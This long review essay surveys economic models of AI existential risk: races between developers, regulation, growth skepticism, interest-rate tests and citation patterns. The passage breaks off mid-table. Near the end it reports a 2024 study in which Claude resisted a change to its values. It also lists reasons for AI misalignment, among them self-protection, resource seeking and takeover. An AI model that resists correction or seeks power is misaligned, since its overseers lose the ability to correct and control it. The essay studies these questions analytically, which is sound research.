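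## 2016 to 2026: races between developers and rules to slow them

Competing developers run the AI industry, and each keeps most of the reward for winning the race but bears only part of the harm. A model with a single planner therefore can't predict how fast developers will move or which rules would slow them down, even if it settles whose lives count.

### Cutting corners to win

Many later papers build on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that was published in a journal in 2016. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, ability minus safety, wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't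 care who succeeds, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own ability or anyone else's. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. The cost is an extra risk of ε, but only in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The two balance at

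s = µ ÷ (e × n)

Adding teams reduces safety, because a team that will probably lose risks little by being careless. With µ = 2 and enmity e = 1, two teams take full precautions, while five choose a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent risk of disaster. Halving the enmity cuts the risk with five teams to 20 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when enmity is 1:

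| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 2 | 5 teams, µ = 2 | 2 teams, µ = 10 | 5 teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own ability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. When every team's ability is public, the leading team can take only as much care over safety as its lead over the runner-up allows, so closer races are more dangerous.

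There are exceptions. If teams know only their own ability and ability matters a lot (µ = 10), five teams are safer than two, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak. If ability matters very little and enmity is below 1, public knowledge of abilities is safer than private knowledge.

### How many developers?

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that a race is most dangerous with two developers and becomes safer as more join. In this model, every developer deploys its AI, and a catastrophe occurs if the least restricted system crosses an unknown threshold. A developer that restricts its AI more than its rivals do falls behind without making anyone safer, so all developers end up with the same level of restriction, which is determined by the one that most wants to win.

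Catastrophe is worth −1, losing is worth 0 and winning is worth π. With N developers, the pull towards looser restrictions is proportional to

(N − 1)π ÷ [N(N + π)]

When π is 0.5, this gives a pull of 0.100 for two developers, 0.095 for three and 0.043 for ten. With more rivals, each developer's expected share of the prize is smaller, and a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins. But two is the worst number only if π is at most 1. If the prize is twice as large as the loss from a catastrophe, the pull is 0.250 with two developers and 0.267 with three. Polborn's abstract leaves out this condition, although the text mentions that the prize has to be fairly small.

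A year later, Polborn, Bueno de Mesquita and a third co-author reached the opposite conclusion with a different model. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. In Polborn's earlier model, safety reduced competitive strength but used no resources, so competition could not divert resources from safety to speed.

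The newer model also has a critical market size above which the expected value of AGI to the firms changes from positive to negative, but they race to achieve it anyway.

It can be rational for a firm to race to build AGI even if it wouldn't build it without a rival. In a simple example, two firms could build AGI. Safe AGI is worth 4 to its builder and nothing to the other firm, a catastrophe costs each firm 10, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent whoever builds it. Building AGI is then worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6, so a firm with no rival wouldn't try. But if the rival goes ahead, a firm that stays out has an expected loss of 4. Racing with an even chance of winning is worth 1.2 − 4 = −2.8, which is better than −4.

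Co-author Wioletta Dziuda gives this explanation in a 2026 article from the Harris School of Public Policy. It may also explain why some heads of AI companies ask for regulation while investing billions. In the example, a rule that stopped both firms would raise each firm's payoff from −2.8 to 0.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. When there are few firms, it also lowers the risk of doom, because they can put more into safety as well as speed. Above the critical size, it raises the risk. Limits on computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry, and Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The usual drawback of concentration, less benefit for consumers, still applies.

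A firm that can credibly promise to go slowly may also persuade its rivals to slow down, and a government project that puts safety ahead of speed may do the same. The government project seems an odd remedy because it adds a competitor to a model where competitors create the danger, and it works only if the government stays cautious when it starts to lose.

### Fear of a careless rival

In the two-firm example, a firm faces the same expected loss of 4 whether or not it races. Racing is therefore better by 1.2 whether the loss from a catastrophe is 10 or 10,000. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the cancellation effect. The paper, dated December 2025, uses real-options theory, which values the right to delay an irreversible investment. Uncertainty normally makes waiting worthwhile, but in this race waiting protects a firm only from its own mistakes,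 not from its rival's. Tan uses "suicide region" for the conditions in which firms deploy AGI despite a negative expected value, and finds that a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

A firm has more reason to race if it thinks its rival is careless. If it believes the rival's AGI would carry a 60 percent risk and its own only 40 percent, staying out is worth −6 and racing is worth −3.8, so the advantage of racing grows from 1.2 to 2.2. The rival may be reasoning the same way about the first firm.

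The cancellation depends on the rival going ahead regardless. If either firm in the example expected the other to hold back, it would hold back too, since building AGI alone is worth −1.6. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint is stable once the loss from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that this model describes the choice before a race starts, when the rival's acceleration is not yet the default. The disagreement is about whether a firm already in the race can stop and expect its rival to stop too.

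Tan proposes two remedies, liability and prize-sharing. If the winner in the example had to give half the prize to the loser, racing and staying out would both be worth −2.8, so there would be no reason to race. Liability is harder to apply to extinction because nobody would be left to collect damages, but Tan argues that it can still deter unsafe deployment.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competing firms may deploy too early, but may also wait too long because each hopes to learn from the other's experiment. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, firms in their model go from deploying prematurely to deploying too little. When the risk is higher still, nobody deploys early, with or without competition. But these firms can withdraw a product that proves unsafe, so the model's hopeful results apply only to harms that people survive.

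### Stopping when the rival can see it

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why such an agreement is hard to get.

In the model, two firms improve their technology at the same steady pace until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. It keeps earning profits from what it has built but loses business to a rival that continues. The hazard depends only on the more advanced of the two technologies and falls to zero once both firms have stopped, so there is transition risk but no state risk, in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's terms.

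In one of their examples, better technology raises profits at a rate of 30 percent a year, if we treat a unit of time as a year. A firm that moves ahead of a level rival also takes some of its business, which adds another 50 percent. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 40 percent. These parameters, which Fudenberg and Koh chose to draw a graph, imply three natural stopping points:

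| Stopping point | Years of development | Hazard rate at that point | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the two firms together | 1.0 | 0.30 | 22% |
| Best for a firm whose rival never left the starting line | 1.9 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Best for a firm that believes its level rival will stand still | 3.5 | 0.80 | 78% |

Fudenberg and Koh prove that the more advanced firm always stops between the last two points, which they call the floor and the ceiling. The firms go further than is best for them jointly because each counts the business it would take from the other, although they can't both gain it. They don't pass the ceiling because, at a hazard of 0.8, even taking the rival's business no longer justifies going on. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh plot for these values, both firms go all the way to the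 ceiling. Perfect visibility rules out endless racing, but the firms still run more than three times the risk that would be best for them.

The ceiling fails when firms learn late that a rival has stopped, because the firm that stops first loses business in the meantime and is still in danger. In another example the hazard is constant at 1 a year, so a continuing race ends in disaster after a year on average. Future profits lose value at 10 percent a year. A firm's profits grow at 50 percent a year as its own technology improves and shrink at 25 percent as its rival's does. With current profits set to 1 a year, each course is worth:

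| What the firms do | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| Stop first, rival notices after 1 year on average | 4.7 |
| Stop first, rival notices after 5 years | 1.9 |
| Stop first, rival notices after 15 years | 1.18 |
| Both race forever | 1.18 |
| Stop first, rival never notices | 0.74 |

With perfect monitoring, both firms would stop at once. If a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped, stopping first is worse than racing, and there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops. That is a very long delay when disaster is about a year away. With a hazard of 0.6, the threshold falls to seven years, but few people would expect a halt in frontier AI development to go unnoticed for that long either.

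Shorter delays cause a milder problem. Each firm would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has stopped, so both continue past the ceiling for a while. The expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm sees only an 8 percent chance that its rival is "reasonable", meaning that it would ever stop. If news of whether a firm has stopped takes longer than about 2.3 years on average to reach its rival, the firms can still stop together on an agreed date. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because each firm would rather keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a reasonable rival will soon respond. Better monitoring can therefore make cooperation impossible until news travels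 fast enough to restore it. With these numbers, though, disaster is certain only if each firm puts the chance of a reasonable rival below about 12 percent.

Fudenberg and Koh leave out firms that stop and later restart, which is the main worry about a voluntary pause.

### How much slower a common rule would be

In Gan's paper on competing laboratories, three laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 4.1 percent.

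Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusts how strongly speed affects the chance of winning until the laboratories in the model choose that pace. Discounting and the harm to others that the laboratories ignore explain less than a tenth of the incentive needed for such a fast race, so the model attributes the rest to the contest for the prize. If laboratories actually hurry for some other reason, such as underestimating the danger, Gan's estimate of the contest's effect would wrongly include the effect of that reason.

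In the model Gan uses, when one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow down less than it does, which removes most of the benefit. Requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety still leaves a 54 percent risk. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

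Full openness would slow the race. If every laboratory published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and all would choose the pace they would set if they coordinated. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's ability made the race more dangerous, but in their model a team could still win by skimping on safety. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they release.

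### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

Regulators could cap the risk directly, for instance at the 1 percent a month that the AI Futures Project suggests for each company. A government also has to limit how long this delays development, or a foreign rival may take the lead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan finds that whether a regulator can promise both depends on how productive safety research is.

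Without protection, the final AI system in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as hazardous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the hazard nearly six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, that takes 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to safety. Development takes 18 months at full speed and may be delayed by up to 12 more, for a maximum of 30. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed (17.2 ÷ 30), no policy can meet both the hazard ceiling and the 30-month limit.

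The laboratory needs more than that minimum because it also has to build the AI. Gan's solution is for the laboratory to put everything into safety research first, then follow the original development path at the original speed. This works because computing power quadruples each year. A laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power to match what half would have done a year earlier, and can use the rest for safety. The laboratory can keep both promises this way if productivity is at least 21 percent above the minimum.

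At that productivity, the version that puts all the spare computing power into safety leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the version of the plan with the smallest loss to customers needs only 7.5 months of learning, and they lose 4.1 percent.

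All these figures rest on judgements in the AI Futures Project's scenario, so the 8 percent is not a forecast. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk. Gan infers it from the group's guess that independent risk assessments and a government cap would reduce the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. A regulator who overestimated how much safety research lowers the risk would discover too late that one of the promises could not be kept.

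Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking computing power for safety research from customers with taking it from the development of stronger AI. Taking a limited amount from customers, mostly early on, cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is smaller. Slowing development sacrifices less when customers could not use much of the computing power that finishing development would release.

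### When the rival is another country

The limit on delay stands in for a foreign rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models that rival explicitly as a country six months behind the leader that makes most of its early progress by copying. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. But if the follower is racing, a domestic monthly risk ceiling lowers the danger from the leader's own AI while raising the danger to the world, because it slows the leader late in development, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up.

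If both countries pause, each can gain by secretly resuming development. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheat needs less and less time to reach the frontier. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months two years later. A shorter catch-up time requires more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

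Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement from the start. At the original monitoring cost, verified safety research by both countries extends the agreement to about 26 months. In its own plan for the United States and China, the AI Futures Project proposes a five-year pause.

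## Economists who doubt the premise

Gan's figures come from forecasters who expect very powerful and dangerous AI within a few years. Many economists doubt that AI will transform the economy so soon. Others object that nobody has properly modelled the danger, or that investors would behave differently if they believed in the danger.

### Would slow growth mean low risk?

Acemoglu is probably the best-known sceptic about growth from AI, although he also co-wrote one of the papers on regulating dangerous technology. He estimates the rise in productivity as roughly the share of the economy's tasks that AI takes over, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. He expects companies to automate only about 5 percent of tasks profitably in the near term and productivity to rise by about 0.55 percent over ten years, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on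 the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. This implies an average saving of about 11 percent. At that saving, automating half of all tasks would still raise productivity by only about 5.5 percent in a decade.

Small changes in the assumptions greatly alter these forecasts. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares Acemoglu's original figure of 0.07 percentage points a year with Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.5 to 1.3 points, which depends on how fast firms adopt AI and how many tasks they can profitably automate. Acemoglu also accepts that his forecast depends on what AI can do. He told Lichtenberg in June 2026 that very large gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", which he doubted was near.

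In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Ben Moll and Alex Imas make a stronger case because they think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way and still consider annual growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. That is already a lot, since growth of 4.7 percent a year doubles incomes in 15 years. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

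In their view, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, and not mainly on things that still need human workers or scarce materials.
- Somebody can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- Automated research makes technology improve explosively.

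Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They could win the bet even if their forecast is wrong, because growth of 12 percent would contradict the forecast but still fall below the bet's threshold.

It isn't clear that all five conditions are necessary. Trammell and Korinek found that fully automating production could bring growth of 20 percent a year without faster technological progress. In the model behind Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent once AI does 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Bottlenecks limit how rich people eventually become, but even an economy that only quadrupled over a decade would grow by about 15 percent a year in that time. Moll and Imas agree that standard theory allows all this, but disagree about how quickly real firms and customers would change,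 which growth theory does little to explain.

Slow growth is evidence of a low extinction risk only if growth is slow because AI is weak. Acemoglu expects slow growth for roughly that reason, and an AI that can't do most office work probably can't overpower humanity either. Moll and Imas expect very capable AI in an economy that is slow to use it. Slow adoption would provide some protection, because an AI that runs few factories and power stations has less control over the physical world. But it wouldn't stop an AI from helping somebody design a pathogen, and one of the obstacles to growth that Moll and Imas list, a wave of cyberattacks, is itself a harm from AI.

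Slow growth also makes the gamble less attractive, for the same reason that bottlenecks do. Jones's first planner switches the AI on only if its growth rate is more than six times its yearly extinction hazard. At 10 percent growth, the planner accepts a hazard of up to 1.7 percent a year, but at 4.5 percent growth the limit is 0.75 percent. So anyone persuaded by Moll and Imas should require a safer AI than Jones's planner does at 10 percent growth.

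### Cowen's demand for a model

In spring 2023 Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, challenged people who feared AI doom to produce a formal model of it and submit it to peer review. He compared the problem to climate change. Someone who doubts a climate forecast can examine the model and dispute a particular assumption, whereas the weakest step in a long verbal argument can be hard to find.

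Some formal work already existed, including Aschenbrenner's growth model and the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had divided the case for an AI catastrophe into six steps and multiplied his probabilities for them to get about 5 percent. None of this quite met Cowen's demand, because the danger is an assumption in both models rather than a result, and Carlsmith's six probabilities were his own judgements. Others rejected the demand, arguing that nobody can fit a model to an event that has never happened, and that nobody had a peer-reviewed model showing that AI would be safe.

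The later papers meet part of the challenge. Jones's first paper passed peer review in 2024, and a critic can see exactly how much its conclusion depends on γ. The race models derive how much risk competing developers will take. But the danger itself is still an assumption in these papers. Growiec and Prettner split p(doom) into four probabilities, much as Carlsmith had split it into six, but they don't derive any of the four from their model. In Gans's note on the paperclip AI, the AI decides whether to seek power, which is closer to what Cowen wanted, and the note's conclusion is partly reassuring.

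Climate economists also guess at the probability of the worst outcomes, as Weitzman admitted. But unlike AI economists, they have a tested science of how the danger arises. Physicists can calculate how much a given quantity of greenhouse gas warms the planet. To do the same for AI, researchers would need to show how training determines what a system will try to do, which is more a problem for computer scientists than for economists. Until they solve it, Cowen has good reason to distrust any precise p(doom), including one close to zero.

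### What interest rates can reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed using real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, to infer what investors believe. If people expect to be much richer in future, they want to save less now because an extra dollar will be worth less to them then. If they expect to be dead, they also want to save less. In both cases, borrowers have to offer a higher real interest rate to attract savings.

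Consider a bond that pays one unit of consumption in T years. A saver discounts that payment for time preference and the extinction hazard, as the planner in the climate models did, and also for being richer when it arrives:

price = e^(−ρT) × e^(−δT) × e^(−γgT)

The yearly interest rate r is therefore

r = ρ + δ + γg

One percentage point more extinction hazard raises the rate by one point, and one point more growth raises it by γ points.

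Suppose ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1 and ordinary growth is 2 percent, so that a 30-year bond yields 3 percent. Investors then begin to think that AI might kill everyone before the bond pays out, or might raise growth to 10 percent a year for the whole period:

| What investors expect over the next 30 years | Price today of $1 in 30 years | Real yield |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth for certain | 41 cents | 3.0% |
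| 10% chance of growth at 10% | 37 cents | 3.3% |
| 10% chance of extinction | 37 cents | 3.4% |
| 20% chance of each | 25 cents | 4.6% |
| 40% chance of extinction | 24 cents | 4.7% |

A high yield would show that investors expected something extraordinary, but it would reveal little about whether they expected limitless wealth or extinction. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first posted the argument online in January 2023, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong.

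The table also shows that the test is not very sensitive. A 10 percent chance of extinction within 30 years raises the yield by only about a third of a percentage point, which other influences on interest rates could easily hide. For example, Stephen Miran argued as a Federal Reserve governor that tariffs and other fiscal policies were strongly lowering the natural rate (Christensen and Rudebusch 2026). Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not nearly certain of transformative AI, but weak evidence against a 10 percent risk of extinction. In Jones's spending model, with its units corrected, a risk of that size would justify a very large safety budget.

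Investors also have little to gain from predicting extinction correctly. Markets usually gather information well because an investor who knows better than the crowd can make money by trading against it. An investor who expects the world to end can take out a 30-year loan and spend the money, but gains only the extra spending beforehand and has to repay the loan if the world survives. Betting that bond prices will fall makes money only if other investors become alarmed while there is still time to collect. A small, well-informed group therefore has little reason to make the trades that would move the price.

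This objection weakens the test but doesn't invalidate it. The formula only requires ordinary savers to save less when they expect to die, so interest rates should still rise if most people believed the risk was high, even if nobody could win a bet on it. The test is more informative about growth than about extinction, because somebody who correctly predicted explosive growth would be alive to enjoy the profits.

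Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raised a different difficulty: economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mainly creates new goods, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, people might save more to afford them, and interest rates could fall.

### Bond yields around new AI models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies how interest rates change when investors get news about AI. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It tracks US government bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after.

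Yields fell after the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if the releases had made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction. To see whether the fall could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, chance alone would produce a result this extreme about 4 percent of the time over 15 trading days on either side of a release. Over 30 days it would do so 13 percent of the time, so the evidence for a lasting effect is weaker.

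They also divided the releases by whether the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier or later on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. It moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases where it moved earlier.

In the simple model, r = ρ + δ + γg. With γ at 2, the average fall could mean either that expected annual growth fell by 0.049 percentage points or that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that extra money is worthless. Both readings are hard to believe. If 30 releases had each lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, it would have fallen by almost three points in total, so investors would have had to start with a very high estimate unless other news kept raising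 it.

People have drawn different conclusions from the same basic result. The 2025 version covered releases in 2023 and 2024, and Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered the question in its title with "No". In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, since news about AI moves the price of bonds with no direct connection to it. The size of the movement makes that a reasonable inference, but the direction remains a puzzle.

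Economists have offered several explanations for it:

- **Gains that go to other people.** In a model by Caleb Maresca, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes, the safe interest rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. As Andrews and Farboodi explain the idea, owners of risky assets collect the gains, and the households whose savings determine bond prices expect to be poorer.
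- **Safer government debt.** Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that falling yields need not mean pessimism about AI. If AI brings growth, the government's finances improve and its bonds become safer, so investors accept a lower return.
- **Who can use the model.** Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), separated releases that anybody can download from those the developer keeps under its own control. Yields rose around the downloadable ones and fell around the others.

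Maresca's result threatens the original test as well. If explosive growth can lower interest rates, low rates don't show that investors rule it out.

Other markets give a different impression. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, infer from technology companies' spending that expected growth is high, though very uncertain. High share prices reveal little about extinction, because shares pay nothing to the dead. In the model of Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, people buy AI shares partly as insurance against losing their income to AI, which makes those shares more expensive than others. A higher risk of extinction shrinks that difference because it makes the insurance less likely to pay. (AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen's preface warns that a different result in it is incorrect.)

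### Asking economists directly

Karger and colleagues ran the largest survey of this kind between October 2025 and February 2026, with 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 unusually accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in each group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, compared with official and private forecasts of about 2 percent.

On average, the economists gave a 14 percent chance to "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that case, their median forecast for growth was only 3.5 percent. Experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they expected different economic effects from very capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how capable AI would become. Moll and Imas's dispute with the technologists is likewise mainly about economic effects.

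The survey covered growth, productivity, employment and inequality, and its results include no estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Respondents also judged six policies, including retraining, a universal basic income, a tax on computing power and a "Manhattan Project" to accelerate AI. None of the six would directly test or restrict dangerous systems. Some economists raised existential risk themselves, along with war and social collapse, when they explained their growth forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

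The growth forecasts don't show how the economists would have answered the missing question about extinction. In the rapid scenario, they thought there was an 80 percent chance that growth in 2050 would be between 1 and 7 percent. An economist who saw a 9 percent chance that everybody would be dead by then could still give that range, because an 80 percent range normally leaves out the worst tenth of outcomes.

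The Clark Center at the University of Chicago, which regularly polls panels of prominent economists, took up AI risk in September 2026. Current and former Anthropic employees had publicly warned that AI might wipe out humanity, and the column introducing the poll, Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), begins with p(doom). Its author, Duncan Weldon, remarks that cynics could see why AI companies would exaggerate the power of their technology before selling shares to the public. He then turns to overvalued companies and the concentration of investment in a single industry.

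In the poll, the centre also asked its finance panel whether the money invested in AI endangers the wider economy, and whether the industry's circular financing adds to the danger (Chicago Booth Review, *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?*, 2026). John Cochrane of Stanford disagreed with the first proposition because he thought the biggest dangers were events that hit many industries at once, such as war or a financial crisis. Steve Kaplan of Chicago agreed with it but considered the balance of risk and return "extremely favorable". On circular financing, Jonathan Parker of MIT argued that when chip makers lend to their own customers, more of the losses stay inside the industry and away from banks and pension funds.

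## What the papers cite and what they leave out

In three of the main papers on AI risk, about two thirds of the references are to economics and only one in seventeen is to AI safety research. The table covers the 2023 working paper of *The A.I. Dilemma*, the March 2025 version of Jones's spending paper, and the published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies*.

| Paper | Economics | Philosophy | AI safety | Opinion surveys | Other | Total |
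|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, 2023 | 19 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 29 |
| Jones, 2025 | 28 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 48 |
| Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024 | 21 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 25 |

The categories overlap. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* counts here as philosophy, though many people in AI safety have read it, and a philanthropic foundation's report on explosive growth counts as economics. Moving a few titles to other categories would not change the proportions much.

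The six safety entries cover only four different works, because Jones cites two of them in both of his papers. The papers use all four to introduce the danger. Jones cites his sources as warnings or overviews, while Acemoglu and Lensman cite work on testing AI models for extreme risks to support the assumption that a more capable technology does more damage. The equations come from economics. Jones draws on research on the value of life, and Acemoglu and Lensman draw on research on economic disasters and the adoption of technology.

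Growiec and Prettner drew on much more of this research. Their sections on takeover, alignment and corrigibility alone cite at least ten works on AI safety. These works changed their model but provided no numbers for it. The problem of corrigibility, which they took from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, is one reason their AI can turn deadly decades after a takeover.

### Who cites Jones

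On 31 May 2026 RePEc, an online database of economics research, listed 17 works that cite Jones's article on the AI dilemma. Two, both by Growiec and Prettner, are about extinction. Three more have artificial general intelligence or superintelligence in their titles. Most of the other twelve are on narrower subjects, such as AI in price-setting, deceptive news, the data economy and changing jobs. A title can't show how a paper uses a model, but a paper on price-setting probably mentions extinction only in passing.

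The list of citing works is incomplete, so 17 is a minimum. Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025) cites the article, and Acemoglu and Lensman cite the draft, but neither paper appears on that list or on RePEc's separate list for Jones's working paper. RePEc's page for *How Much Should We Spend*, a book chapter, links only five references and three citing works. Some of the missing citations are brief. For example, Ruan's *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) mentions Jones's trade-off in half a sentence of a long review of the field.

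Citations can also overstate the connection between papers. RePEc's list of works citing Acemoglu and Lensman includes a study of who misses out on a South African welfare payment.

### How misalignment arises

Later papers have at least partly filled two early gaps, races between developers and the welfare of future people. A larger gap is the source of the danger itself. Growiec and Prettner give six reasons why an AI's goals might conflict with human flourishing:

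- Intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.
- Almost any open-ended goal gives an AI a reason to protect itself and acquire resources.
- People can't state exactly what they value, and a stand-in such as GDP stops being a good guide once an AI pushes hard on it.
- Training may produce a different goal from the one its designers specified.
- After a takeover there is no second try.
- Companies in a race have little time to solve the problem.

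All six then disappear into one number, p₃, the probability of misalignment.

Economists already have a theory that could do better, the theory of incomplete contracts. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield applied it to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). No employment contract can list everything an employer wants. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will still walk around a vase, because law, custom and common sense fill the gaps. A robot rewarded only for delivering boxes may knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggested that AI systems would need some way to draw on the same outside rules.

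A small model shows how this could produce danger instead of assuming it. Suppose people need two goods equally, and welfare is the square root of the amount of one multiplied by the amount of the other. Without AI there is half a unit of each, so welfare is 0.5. AI doubles both, but its reward counts only the first good, so it shifts as much as it can from the second to the first:

| Share of the second good that the AI can divert | Welfare |
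|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.87 |
| 87% | 0.50, the same as without AI |
| All of it | 0 |

The AI has the same faulty goal in every row. At first the fault is a nuisance people would tolerate for the extra output, and it becomes fatal only when the AI controls everything. A planner using this model could choose between improving the reward and limiting the AI's power, and compare the sacrifices each would require. None of the extinction models discussed so far offers that choice. Growiec and Prettner come close, because they let the AI maximise a measure of consumption that differs from what people actually want, but they don't estimate how large the difference is likely to be.

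Some of Growiec and Prettner's probabilities should be testable by experiment. They cite a 2024 study in which Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues observed Anthropic's model Claude resisting a change to its values. This bears on p₄, the chance that an AI rejects later correction, but Growiec and Prettner still choose p₄ by guesswork. It would also take a further argument to infer a much more powerful system's behaviour from a language model's behaviour in a test.

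### Probabilities taken from opinion

Growiec and Prettner took most of their estimates of p(doom) from the website of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. The estimates range from below 0.01 percent for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to above 95 percent for Eliezer Yudkowsky. For each estimate, Growiec and Prettner chose values of p₁ to p₄ whose product roughly matches it. Many other sets of values would also match, and they warn readers not to attribute the ones they chose to the people named.

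A survey at least puts the same question to everybody. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from a panel of experts questioned in May and June 2026. They estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median answers depended on how far AI had advanced by 2030:

| Progress in AI by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
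|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
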